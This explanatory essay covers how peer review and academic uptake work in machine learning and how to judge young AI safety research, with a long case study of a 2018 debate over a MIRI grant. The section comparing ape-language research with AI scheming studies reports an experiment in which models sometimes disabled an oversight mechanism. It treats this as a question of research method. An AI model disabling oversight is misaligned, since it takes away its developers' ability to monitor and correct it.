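# How long academic review and acceptance of a new research field take, and how to judge AI safety research in the meantime

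## How research is reviewed, published and taken up

Peer review is the assessment of a research paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. In most sciences it determines what enters the permanent literature, and it strongly influences who gets hired and funded. After peer review, a new field faces a slower, informal judgement as researchers elsewhere decide whether to use the work, teach it and spend grant money on it. A young field can therefore go for years with a thin record and no settled reputation. Funders, hiring committees and students have to judge it in the meantime, and they disagree about how. Some want a peer-reviewed record before they take a field seriously. Others would judge the work by other means, or have the field build its own review venues. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is a current example of such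 a field.

### A paper at a journal

Authors usually show a draft to a few trusted colleagues before submitting it to a journal, and in economics and physics they often post it publicly as well. They submit it to one journal at a time. Most journals refuse a manuscript that another journal is considering, because referees are unpaid and a second set would duplicate the work of the first.

*The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013) describes the steps from submission to publication. At many journals, the editor first screens submissions and quickly rejects the clearly unsuitable ones. The rest go to referees, specialists who report on the paper's merits and faults. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes, and may send a revised version back to the referees. Selective journals, especially in business and management, often run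 several rounds of review, and some authors withdraw because they find the requested changes unacceptable. After acceptance, the journal copy-edits and typesets the paper, and the author checks the final version. At a traditional print journal, the paper then waits for space in an issue, and this wait alone can take a year or more if the backlog is large. Many journals now post accepted papers online in the meantime.

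Papers took an average of nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and eighteen in business and economics, but those figures count only the time at the journal that published the paper. As Björk and Solomon point out, they leave out the time spent in review at any journals that had rejected it earlier.

Referees at most journals judge both whether the work is sound and whether it matters. At a few large online journals, of which PLoS ONE is the best known, referees check only scientific validity and leave readers to judge the result's importance. Referees can reject a paper in a new field because it contains an error or because they do not care about its question, and a count of rejections does not distinguish between these reasons.

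### A paper at a machine-learning conference

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI systems, publish mostly through large yearly conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Each conference has one submission deadline and one decision date for all papers. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS took submissions until 6 May, released reviews on 22 July and announced decisions on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. It scheduled the conference for December.

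The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes what happens in those weeks. Authors anonymously submit up to nine pages of main text. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids when assigning papers. Each reviewer grades the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 to 6, and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 2 means the reviewer quite likely did not understand the central parts of the paper. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors what might change the outcome.

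The authors then have a few days to write a rebuttal, a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review. They may report new results but may not upload a revised paper. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper for a week, and the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors for another week before the chairs decide. Unlike journal editors, the chairs can't ask for a major revision, so if the problems are too large for a rebuttal to fix, the authors get a rejection and advice to submit the revised work elsewhere. Accepted papers go into the proceedings, the conference's published collection, and the organisers make the reviews of those papers public.

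Reviewers are largely authors who have submitted papers themselves, because submissions have grown too fast for any other arrangement. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICML 2026 requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with every paper they submit, and anyone who submits four or more papers must help run the process (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). NeurIPS withholds the reviews of an author's own papers while that author's reviews of other papers are overdue.

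ICLR (2026) reported that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, about four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which was 27% of all valid submissions. Because authors withdrew about 5,000 submissions before a decision, the acceptance rate among the papers that remained was higher, at 39%.

When a conference draws its reviewers from its authors, it gets many experts on popular subjects and few on others. NeurIPS warns its area chairs that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't" and asks them to correct for the bias. It also lets authors label a paper as a high-risk idea with preliminary results, so that reviewers can read it as one, but says the bar for such papers should be high.

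### Why conferences outrank journals in computer science

In computing, the conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in most disciplines a conference talk precedes a journal article. Vardi wrote in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* that he knew of no other scientific community that publishes mainly through conferences. In October 2020, about 2.5 million of the 4.9 million publications listed in dblp, a bibliographic database for computer science, had appeared in conference proceedings, according to *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021).

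Speed is the usual explanation for computer scientists' preference for conferences over journals. In 1999 the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* gave universities three reasons why experimental computer scientists preferred them. A paper reached print in seven months instead of one to two years, its authors presented it to their peers, and it received four or five evaluations, compared with two or three at a journal. The Association acknowledged that conferences impose tight page limits and leave little time for polish. It added that theorists, whose work resembles mathematics, had traditionally expanded their conference papers into journal articles.

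Jonathan Grudin doubted that speed was the cause. In Communications of the ACM's *Technology, Conferences, and Community*, he observed that neuroscience and physics also move quickly but kept their journals, and that computer scientists in Europe and Asia did not switch when the Americans did. He attributed the switch to cheap printing. By the early 1980s, word processors let organisers produce decent-looking proceedings before a meeting. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society, printed many more copies than attendees needed and sold the rest by mail at a very low price. Conference papers became easy to obtain and libraries kept them, which had been the purpose of journals. Conferences then became more selective. In Grudin's own field, human-computer interaction, acceptance rates fell from almost 50% to 15% before settling between 20% and 25%. He estimated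 that no more than 15% of the work in the field's selective conferences ever reached a journal.

Grudin's account explains the geography better, but the Association's reasons may still explain why researchers kept publishing in conferences once they had started. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, urged them to stop in a 2009 column for Communications of the ACM, *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up*. He argued that the web had removed conferences' speed advantage, and that two or three careful referee reports are better than four or five rushed ones. Computer scientists did not follow his advice, and Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, still call peer-reviewed conferences the primary venue, "on par with or preferred to journals."

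Machine learning has journals, which accept papers all year round. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers to its December meeting, a small number compared with the thousands of papers that a single conference accepts. An evaluator from biology or economics who judges a machine-learning researcher's record by its journal articles will badly underrate it.

### Preprints, workshops and forum posts

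Journals and the main tracks of conferences are archival, which means the version they publish counts as the permanent one. Authors may not have the same paper under review at two archival venues at once. Researchers also publish in several non-archival venues, where papers get much lighter checks.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public without peer review, usually on a server. The largest server for computer science is arXiv, where volunteer experts look over each submission. The site's guide *Volunteer Moderators* describes a quick check that the paper is filed under the right subject and is likely to interest professional researchers. The paper goes up unless a moderator raises a problem, and nobody checks its proofs or reruns its experiments.

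The checks have become stricter as AI-written submissions have multiplied. Authors who post unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported. The server also now relies on outside peer review to filter computer science surveys and position papers (papers that argue for a view), according to The Decoder. Researchers can therefore no longer count on posting a purely argumentative paper first and finding reviewers later. Ordinary research papers are exempt from this change.

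Researchers can post a preprint without hurting the paper's chances at a conference. NeurIPS allows submissions that are already online under their authors' names and tells reviewers not to search for the online versions.

A workshop is a small meeting, often attached to a conference, where people discuss unfinished work. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for three reviews per paper, which seems close to the main conference's practice. They suggest a timetable with one month between submission and decision. Workshop papers do not enter the proceedings, and authors can submit the full paper to an archival venue after presenting early results at a workshop.

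A forum post is an article on a public discussion site, and the main sites for AI safety are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Moderators control who may post, but no editor sends the article to referees. Any checking comes after publication, from readers who vote and comment. Specialists can criticize a post on a popular topic in detail within a day, but a post with a serious mistake can also go unread. Companies' reports on their own AI systems also have no outside referees unless the company recruits them.

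### Four clocks

People who complain that academia took years over an idea may mean any of four different delays. Two of these are review delay and total delay. Review delay is the time from submitting a paper to a venue until that venue accepts it. Total delay runs from the first public or submitted version to peer-reviewed publication, including every rejection on the way. Two computer scientists at Edinburgh, Sutton and Gong (2017), describe how total delay can grow much longer than review delay. A conference rejects a paper, the authors wait several months for the next deadline, and the same thing happens again. Computer scientists call this "conference ping-pong".

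Uptake is the use of a result or research area by people outside the group that began it. Citations, courses, posts, grants and products are all imperfect measures of it. The Computing Research Association cautioned in 1999 that people download software they never run, and that popularity differs from impact. The academic verdict is the relevant research community's settled judgement on whether a line of work is sound and worth doing. Historians can usually date it only to within a few years, and people at the time often cannot tell whether the community has reached it.

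In an invented example, two researchers at a small institute propose a new way to test whether an AI system is hiding information from its users. They post a preprint in March 2027 and submit it to a conference in May. In August, a doctoral student at a university abroad builds on the preprint. In September, the conference reviewers reject it as too speculative. The researchers send an improved version to a second conference in January 2028, which accepts it in May and publishes it in July. Few other researchers build on it. Around 2032 the method begins to appear in university courses, and by 2036 most specialists regard it as a standard tool.

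The review delay was four months and the total delay was sixteen months. Uptake began after five months, before any venue had accepted the paper, and became common after about five years. The verdict took nine years. Acceptance reflects the judgment of a handful of reviewers over one summer, so specialists might still have found in 2036 that the test rested on a false assumption, even after the paper had been published at a respectable conference and cited hundreds of times.

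### AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to prevent serious harm when the systems do not. Their work covers systems more capable than the people overseeing them. In experimental work, researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, test them for deception, or study a model's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Other work is closer to mathematics and philosophy. In agent foundations, the theoretical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), researchers study what ideal reasoning and decision-making would look like for an artificial agent. A research agenda is a stated set of problems and methods that a group plans to pursue over several years.

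Much of the field began outside universities. MIRI is an independent non-profit in California, and AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later built large safety teams. Researchers at these organizations do not need journal articles for tenure, and many wanted quick answers from the few others working on the same problems, so they published where those people would read their work. Their experimental papers often go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, usually after a preprint. Findings about a company's own models may appear only in its reports, and much of the early theory appeared in forum posts or in papers on an institute's website. A reader who searches only journals and conference proceedings will find much of the experimental work but miss a lot of the theory.

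## The view that a new field should be judged by its peer-reviewed record

In early 2018, a philosopher of science wrote a forum post objecting to a $3.75 million grant that MIRI had received a few months before from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. She addressed the post to the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good and supplied much of AI safety's early money. Her post and the long argument beneath it are a good introduction to the view that a new field should earn its funding through peer-reviewed work.

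She accepted that AI safety was important and deserved money, but she objected to how the funder had chosen this group. As far as she could tell, the decision rested on one anonymous expert's admiration for "Logical Induction", a MIRI paper on assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. No journal had published the paper, and she could find no MIRI journal article since 2015. She wrote to MIRI but had heard nothing by the time she posted. Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share it.

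### What the funder had done

MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called the grant by far the largest contribution the institute had ever received. The philosopher compared it with the European Research Council's starting grants, which are among the most prestigious in Europe. These are worth about €1.5 million and, by her account, fund a team of five for five years. MIRI's grant covered three years, so the gap was wider per year than in total, at more than three to one. But a starting grant pays for one project, while Open Philanthropy meant to cover about half the budget of a whole institute. She also pointed out that the grant was over seven times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2016. That overstates the change, because yearly support rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million.

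Open Philanthropy's published reasons, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, are short but go further than her summary. It had kept the 2016 grant small because a review by outside experts left it with doubts about MIRI's approach, and because it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. Then a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Nobody of similar standing had been so enthusiastic before. Open Philanthropy added that it would not normally give any lab a comparable grant for this reason alone. The review strengthened an existing case for funding MIRI, which included its long history with the problem and its closeness to the funder's own values.

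In the same explanation, the funder admitted that the balance of opinion among its technical advisers still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. It funded MIRI because it now saw a nontrivial chance that the work would turn out to be extremely valuable.

So Open Philanthropy had heard from several experts and had followed the most enthusiastic one's judgment. A panel that decided by majority or by average score would probably have turned MIRI down. The philosopher would see that as a reason to have a panel, but a funder that expects most of its grants to fail and a few to succeed spectacularly would see it as a reason not to have one.

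### What she proposed instead

Her starting point was that an important topic does not make every project on it a good one. She later gave the example of vaccines. However much funders liked a vaccine project's aim and its team's enthusiasm, they would still ask whether the methods could reach the aim, what the team would do if those methods failed, and whether another group was already further along. Only people who do research in the area can answer such questions well.

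She wanted the funder to publish an open call naming the questions it wanted answered, and to have a panel of specialists judge both the proposals and the applicants' competence. The winners would get an ordinary-sized first grant with milestones, and would have to show results before getting more. The funder could also split the money between two groups in case one failed. She came to agree with her critics that a raw count of publications is a poor measure. She would accept one paper with a decent impact, or a few over several years that other researchers had visibly taken up.

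This demand is more reasonable than the phrase "peer-reviewed record" suggests, and part of it already had a precedent. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held the field's first formal call for proposals, with a selection panel. Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to fund more projects. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the funder as very pleased with the applications and the panel's decisions.

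One of her critics doubted that an open call would work while researchers were still looking for the field's basic questions. He thought existing teams would describe their current work in the new vocabulary, and the funder would end up paying for ordinary research. This risk is familiar from grant applications, but a panel of specialists is better placed to spot relabelled work than a funder's generalist staff, so it is a reason to choose the panel carefully.

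Her advice to spread the money was less compelling, since the funder was already doing so across the field. Commenters pointed to its grants of $5.6 million to a group at Berkeley and $30 million to OpenAI. Staging the funding would have had little downside, and nobody in the discussion gave a good reason against it. When in 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, it named a committee as the grant's investigator, whereas for the 2017 grant it had named one staff member. This followed her advice only in part, at most, because a committee of grantmakers is not a panel of specialists in mathematical logic.

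### From catching errors to earning trust

The general argument for a peer-reviewed record is that referees catch mistakes, so other researchers can safely build on the papers that pass. Because referees come from outside the group that did the work, they also notice assumptions that its members have stopped questioning. Their review gives the public, which cannot check the work itself, some reason to believe it.

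The first step suits MIRI's kind of theory well, which consists largely of definitions and proofs, because a logician can check a proof without caring about advanced AI. The philosopher relied on this when people told her that academics were biased against the subject. She suggested asking them a narrow question about the method, where bias would have less effect. A referee is less able to judge whether the definitions capture the right problem. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had doubts about both the technical quality of the work and whether it addressed the right problem, and a journal could have settled only the doubts about technical quality.

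Her second step was the strong claim that other scholars can treat a result as even minimally reliable only after peer review, whether at a journal or for a conference's proceedings. This is wrong as a description of machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, told the AI news site Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. The specialists who build on those papers can judge them unaided, but acceptance at a good venue is useful information for readers who can't, such as government officials or biologists.

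Writing for publication may also improve the work before any referee sees it. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay calling for AI safety to become a respected academic field, argues that writing papers forces researchers to replace high-level ideas with concrete problems and solutions, and that a lack of such problems has kept some excellent researchers away. One reader replied that academics under this pressure would choose small problems they could finish quickly with current systems, and would never reach the difficult core. That objection is strong for agent foundations but much weaker for experiments on existing models, because a researcher can contribute little to those without a concrete question.

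The worry about shared blind spots is understandable given how closely AI safety researchers live and work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often share funders, offices and homes. Transformer is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from fairly close to the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 why safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided the usual machine-learning venues. They did not know how to write such papers, they were too busy, or, more worryingly for a funder, everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

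A company reviewing its own papers has an interest in protecting its products that journal referees don't have, though referees have their own prejudices. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look.

Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's best interests. Transformer argues that peer review, credentials and long training help to earn that confidence, and that AI safety researchers gave up some of it when they built their own institutions. This is plausible, but the survey was about scientists in general and can't show how much of the confidence is due to peer review. The philosopher had a more immediate fear, that a journalist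 might find the MIRI grant and use it to argue that effective altruists were not effective at all.

### Talking apes and scheming machines

The most detailed recent warning about insularity is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which compares experiments on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend it to have. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and they asked for better methods because they take the risk seriously.

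The ape research began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. Researchers wrote down the most impressive moments and seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

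Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for the same result from his own chimpanzee, Nim. But he documented and counted every interaction between Nim and the trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they wanted. Nim's most famous sentence was sixteen signs of repeated demands for an orange. Funders withdrew from the whole field after Terrace published.

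Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in the scheming literature up to mid-2025: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human motives to models. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs. The models then came across information that their developers wanted something else, and had the chance to disable an oversight mechanism, which they sometimes did. This could be scheming or obedience to an unusually forceful instruction, and researchers need comparison runs with a milder instruction to tell which. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that many of the methods were too weak to support strong claims either way. They also noted that a small set of overlapping authors had written most of the papers, and that these authors belonged to a close community that already expected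 very powerful AI soon.

All this is stronger evidence for outside scrutiny than for peer review. The Gardners described Washoe's progress in Science, one of the most selective journals, in 1969, and the excitement lasted another decade. Referees read a manuscript, so they could not see the trainers' prompting, which was visible only on film. The correction, also published in Science, came from a researcher inside the field who kept complete records and was willing to publish a result he disliked. Summerfield and colleagues issued their own criticism as a preprint.

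Peer review is better suited to catching work that repeats existing methods. Researchers in natural language processing, the academic study of how computers handle language, told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, often "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. They blamed the newcomers' lack of contact with mainstream academic venues. A referee who knows the older literature can point out a missing citation in a single line. It does not follow that work done outside those venues is never new. In the discussion of *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one reader credited most of the progress in mechanistic interpretability to Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another answered that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for estimating which inputs led a model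 to its prediction. Both were right, and researchers would waste less time if each side read the other's papers.

### How well the replies work

The philosopher's critics were strongest on the facts about MIRI's publications. Several told her that in computer science a conference paper counts for at least as much as a journal article, which is correct and undermines her original complaint. One found that two papers on MIRI's list from 2016 onward had appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue, although one of the two was written by two people who didn't work at MIRI. She later corrected her post to mention five conference papers from 2016. She accepted that conference proceedings count but still believed that the rigorous checking happens in journals, a view few people in machine learning would share.

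The same critic had once compared MIRI's output with that of Norwegian computer scientists, who each published roughly half a paper to one paper a year. MIRI published peer-reviewed technical work at about the same rate per person. He called the comparison very broad and said he would not be surprised to find groups that did better. The comparison answers the charge that MIRI hardly published, but not her later question of whether anyone outside MIRI had used the papers.

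He also told her that parts of "Logical Induction" had appeared in 2017 at TARK, a respectable but smaller conference on rationality and knowledge. She had not known this, and replied that a peer-reviewed publication was the kind of thing she had been looking for. His point fully answers her criticism and removes the most striking detail in her post. It is a weaker defense of Open Philanthropy, which didn't mention the conference when it explained the grant.

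A more ambitious reply was that no suitable experts existed, because AI safety researchers had not yet agreed on their questions or methods, and that a panel drawn from ordinary machine learning would be judging the wrong thing. She answered with the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents drift. She thought that Wegener was far too sure of himself and that his theory had serious problems, but that geologists could still have seen it was worth working on because there were clear ways to develop it. She was distinguishing whether a theory is promising enough to deserve further effort from whether the evidence already establishes it. *Rationally warranted promise*, by Duerr and Fischer, recounts several criteria that philosophers have proposed for judging promise. If she is right, being young doesn't exempt a field from outside judgement. But her example has a weakness,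 because many geologists of Wegener's day rejected his theory, too early in her view, and a panel of them might well have refused to fund him.

Some commenters said that a private funder could spend its own money as it liked. She replied that she was asking whether the method picked good research, which does not depend on who pays. Others cited a 2016 policy in which Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff who had to do so might avoid good bets that were hard to explain. That adequately explains the lack of a full public justification, but outsiders still cannot tell a good bet that is hard to explain from a bad one.

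Even a commenter who preferred Open Philanthropy's approach over panels agreed that she had a point about transparency. She suggested that Open Philanthropy could have published the review with identifying details removed. In such a small field, the reasoning alone might have identified the reviewer, who had not agreed to publication. Still, Open Philanthropy could have asked for a page of technical comments written for publication, so that other logicians could say where they disagreed.

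## The view that early silence from academia says little

Many of the philosopher's critics thought she could learn almost nothing from MIRI's short publication list. Their view assumes only that a new field would look much the same from the outside early on whether its work was good or bad, so it doesn't require a low opinion of academics.

Academic silence is evidence against a research agenda only if academics ignore good agendas less often than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder gives a new agenda a 20% chance of being worthwhile, and that academics ignore 90% of worthwhile agendas and 97% of worthless ones for their first three years. If the funder learns that academics have ignored this agenda for its first three years, it should lower its estimate from 20% to about 19%.

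The calculation changes if academics have reviewed the work. Suppose the researchers submitted their main paper to three conferences and all three rejected it, which would happen to 30% of good agendas and 70% of bad ones. The estimate then falls to about 10%. The content of the reviews can change it further, since a mistake in the central proof is a much more serious criticism than "too speculative". If the researchers never submitted the paper, its absence from the proceedings reflects their own choice rather than any referee's opinion.

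MIRI has chosen to submit some of its work to journals before other work. In autumn 2016, its staff said they were submitting "Logical Induction" to journals. They said another line of theory, called optimal predictors, was useful for their research but not for building relations with academics, and that they might revise it for publication at some point. The lack of a journal article on optimal predictors therefore doesn't show that academics rejected it.

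People give four reasons for expecting good work to meet silence, and some are much better than others.

### Whether anyone is qualified to judge

The critic who told the philosopher that no suitable experts existed accepted panels in some cases. He thought Open Philanthropy would have wanted one for a mainstream project, such as getting an AI system to carry skills from one racing game to another. But he doubted that machine-learning researchers' expertise in what will work soon gave them any special insight into much more advanced systems. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had spent three years writing just to get the basic intuitions across, and had reached only a small group.

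This is believable for forecasts of advanced AI, but less so for a particular paper. Before Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, gave only an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think one of the submitted results good on its own. He later explained that the proof was easy and took less than a week, and that the achievement was noticing which question to ask. Reviewers could not see that from the proof. A sceptic replied that an Open Philanthropy staff member who had worked with MIRI before had spent over 100 hours on its research and was still unconvinced. The sceptic thought that if this person couldn't follow the work, it sounded closer to mysticism than to research.

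The sceptic lost his $1,000 bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. But he lost because of the outside researcher's admiring review of "Logical Induction", and Open Philanthropy would hardly have relied on that review unless it believed at least one outsider was qualified to judge. The shortage of qualified judges is a reason to search harder for them and to expect them to disagree.

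### Betting against the doubters

A funder might accept that the experts are competent and still back an idea that most of them doubt. In *Hits-based giving*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), who then had to approve Open Philanthropy's grants, explained why it was willing to do this. Such a funder tries to maximise expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Work that is more than 90% likely to fail can therefore deserve money if success would be large enough. At an event in New York, Karnofsky imagined ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and the tenth succeeds well enough to justify all ten (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

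His historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He reasoned that an idea with strong evidence and expert support has probably been funded already, so a funder that insists on both will miss the biggest successes. He admitted that famous successes can mislead when nobody has counted the failures. He was less worried about this because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the leading philanthropists concerned with the same issue.

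The arithmetic is right, but it concerns what to do about expert doubt, which is still evidence about whether a project will succeed. If that doubt should lower the chance of success in Karnofsky's example from 10% to 5%, the risky grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one. In the same essay, Open Philanthropy called it a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with its view of a topic. Karnofsky also warned that a funder with only a superficial understanding may end up collecting projects that others turned down for good reasons.

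The funder has since described the policy more carefully. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer safer grants. The funder now asks for clear goals and "legible outputs", meaning results that outsiders can recognise, and it won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. It looks for strong track records, and its staff forecast each grant's chances of success and later check those forecasts against the results. This is much closer to what the philosopher wanted in 2018, though the funder still doesn't require consensus.

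Its main scientific success is David Baker's protein-design laboratory at the University of Washington, which it began funding in 2017. Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Traditional funders had been reluctant to back his plan to use machine learning, but he was already a leader in his field. His case is therefore evidence for funding a proven academic's unproven idea, but much weaker evidence for funding people whom academia has never assessed.

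### What academics are rewarded for

Academics may also avoid a problem because working on it would damage their careers, as Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In a warm review, *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the book is about when it is rational to act as if you know better than the leading experts.

In Yudkowsky's simplified model, a project needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers compete for citations, and funders compete for prestige. A cheap way to save many lives might earn few citations and no prestige. A researcher willing to give up citations to work on it can't find a grant, and a funder willing to give up prestige can't find a qualified researcher. If only one side had bad incentives, a single altruist in the right place could fix the problem. Because both sides do, the project stays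 undone for years, even though no one has judged it a bad idea.

Yudkowsky tested this reasoning on his wife's winter depression. The standard treatment is half an hour in front of a 10,000-lux lamp, and it fails for many patients. He searched for studies of much more light, found none, and put up more than a hundred bulbs around their flat, which seemed to mostly cure her. One case is weak evidence that the treatment works in general, and a reader soon pointed him to someone who had already tried the idea and written about it online. Still, he was right not to be put off by the missing studies, because he could try the lights and see within months whether they helped, which nobody can do with agent foundations research.

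Yudkowsky's other main example is weaker. He wrote that he had recognised, without being an expert in economic policy, that the Bank of Japan's mistakes were costing the country trillions of dollars. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that Yudkowsky was wrong about this and that the error undermined a key point in the book. Yudkowsky's model of incentives doesn't depend on Japan. But he used the example to show that an outsider could tell when the experts had failed, and a funder who overrules academics needs that skill.

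Few academics would dispute that their incentives are imperfect. Trueblood et al. (2025) observe in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* that the academic credit system often favours prestigious publications and measures such as citation counts. Someone with 23 years in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, commenting on a forum post about academia called *Some problematic aesthetics of what constitutes good work*, recalled deciding at the start not to play the publishing game.

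AI safety also had a reputation problem. David Krueger told Transformer that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. People who feel that way are unlikely to read the papers, so we can learn little about the papers from their silence. For the field's early years, this is probably the best of the four reasons, though it can be a convenient excuse.

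Forums also reward the wrong things. When Yudkowsky posted a chapter of the book on LessWrong, several readers complained that the site favoured beautifully written explanations of fairly simple ideas over dense work with more substance. A researcher who leaves academia for a forum gets different blind spots, which is useful for the world as long as some researchers stay in academia.

### Too slow for AI

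Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI systems. He told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A model that was new when a paper was submitted may therefore be outdated by the time peer review ends.

Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. He was describing this view and did not say that he agreed with it.

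Hobbhahn complains about the wait, but authors can avoid most of it by posting a preprint on the day they submit, so that others can read the paper during the three months of review. The delay explains why a recent result has no acceptance yet, but it's a poor explanation for why a group has submitted nothing in three years. A preprint doesn't help Hilton's hypothetical researcher, who objects to the writing itself. But that person should worry about mistakes more than most, because a team with two years left could lose one of them to a confused idea that a stranger would have spotted in a week.

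Hobbhahn's argument about speed also applies much better to tests of a particular model, which go out of date quickly, than to more lasting work. It gives little support to agent foundations, because a theorem about ideal reasoning doesn't go out of date quickly.

### Why safety researchers did not submit

Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023) responds to the three reasons he kept hearing from safety researchers for avoiding machine-learning venues. It is a short, stylised dialogue condensed from a few conversations, not a survey.

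When the researchers say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, Krueger asks about people they don't know who might have valuable expertise. He adds that machine-learning researchers are becoming more interested in safety. If the safety researchers don't know how to write such papers, he suggests, they could learn or hire someone. They reply that they are too busy, and he concludes that funders should make their money conditional on legible outputs. He later suggests, more cynically, that leaving research unpublished protects the people who did it, because newcomers have to go through them and no better-qualified rival can make their work obsolete.

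None of the three reasons has to do with the quality of the work or with academics turning it down. Several readers rejected the moat theory, and one plausibly suggested instead that academic writing is boring and that people exaggerate how burdensome boring tasks are.

The best defence of not submitting came from a reader who works on AI alignment using ideas from neuroscience. He argued that anyone who can write a machine-learning paper can write a blog post in the same vocabulary in far less time, with a comparable chance of reaching the same people. Many conference papers go unread anyway, and authors who want something citable can post a preprint. He thought that getting some projects into a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on his alignment work in two years, but he did email neuroscientists about their papers.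 Some told him that he might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to have read them closely.

It evidently worked for him. Another commenter replied that he was unusually energetic, that the typical member of the community would do far better to engage with outsiders as he did, and that doing so without peer-reviewed papers is in many ways harder than publishing them. A third had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors and assumed there was a reason for that. Some found an article so loosely tied to code or mathematics that they couldn't even call it wrong. So a blog post can reach specialists if its author seeks them out, but a specialist who comes across it alone may well dismiss it because the author is unknown. The author also does the work of writing a paper, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who can build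 on it, so authors who consider only their own convenience will publish too little.

### The same excuses for bad research

All four reasons are open to the objection that a crank could use them word for word. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can say that no existing expert understands the new physics, that the payoff would be enormous, that professors fear for their careers and that the world can't wait for peer review. Yudkowsky similarly warned that anyone who uses his method and relaxes their self-criticism even slightly can argue that almost any institution is failing.

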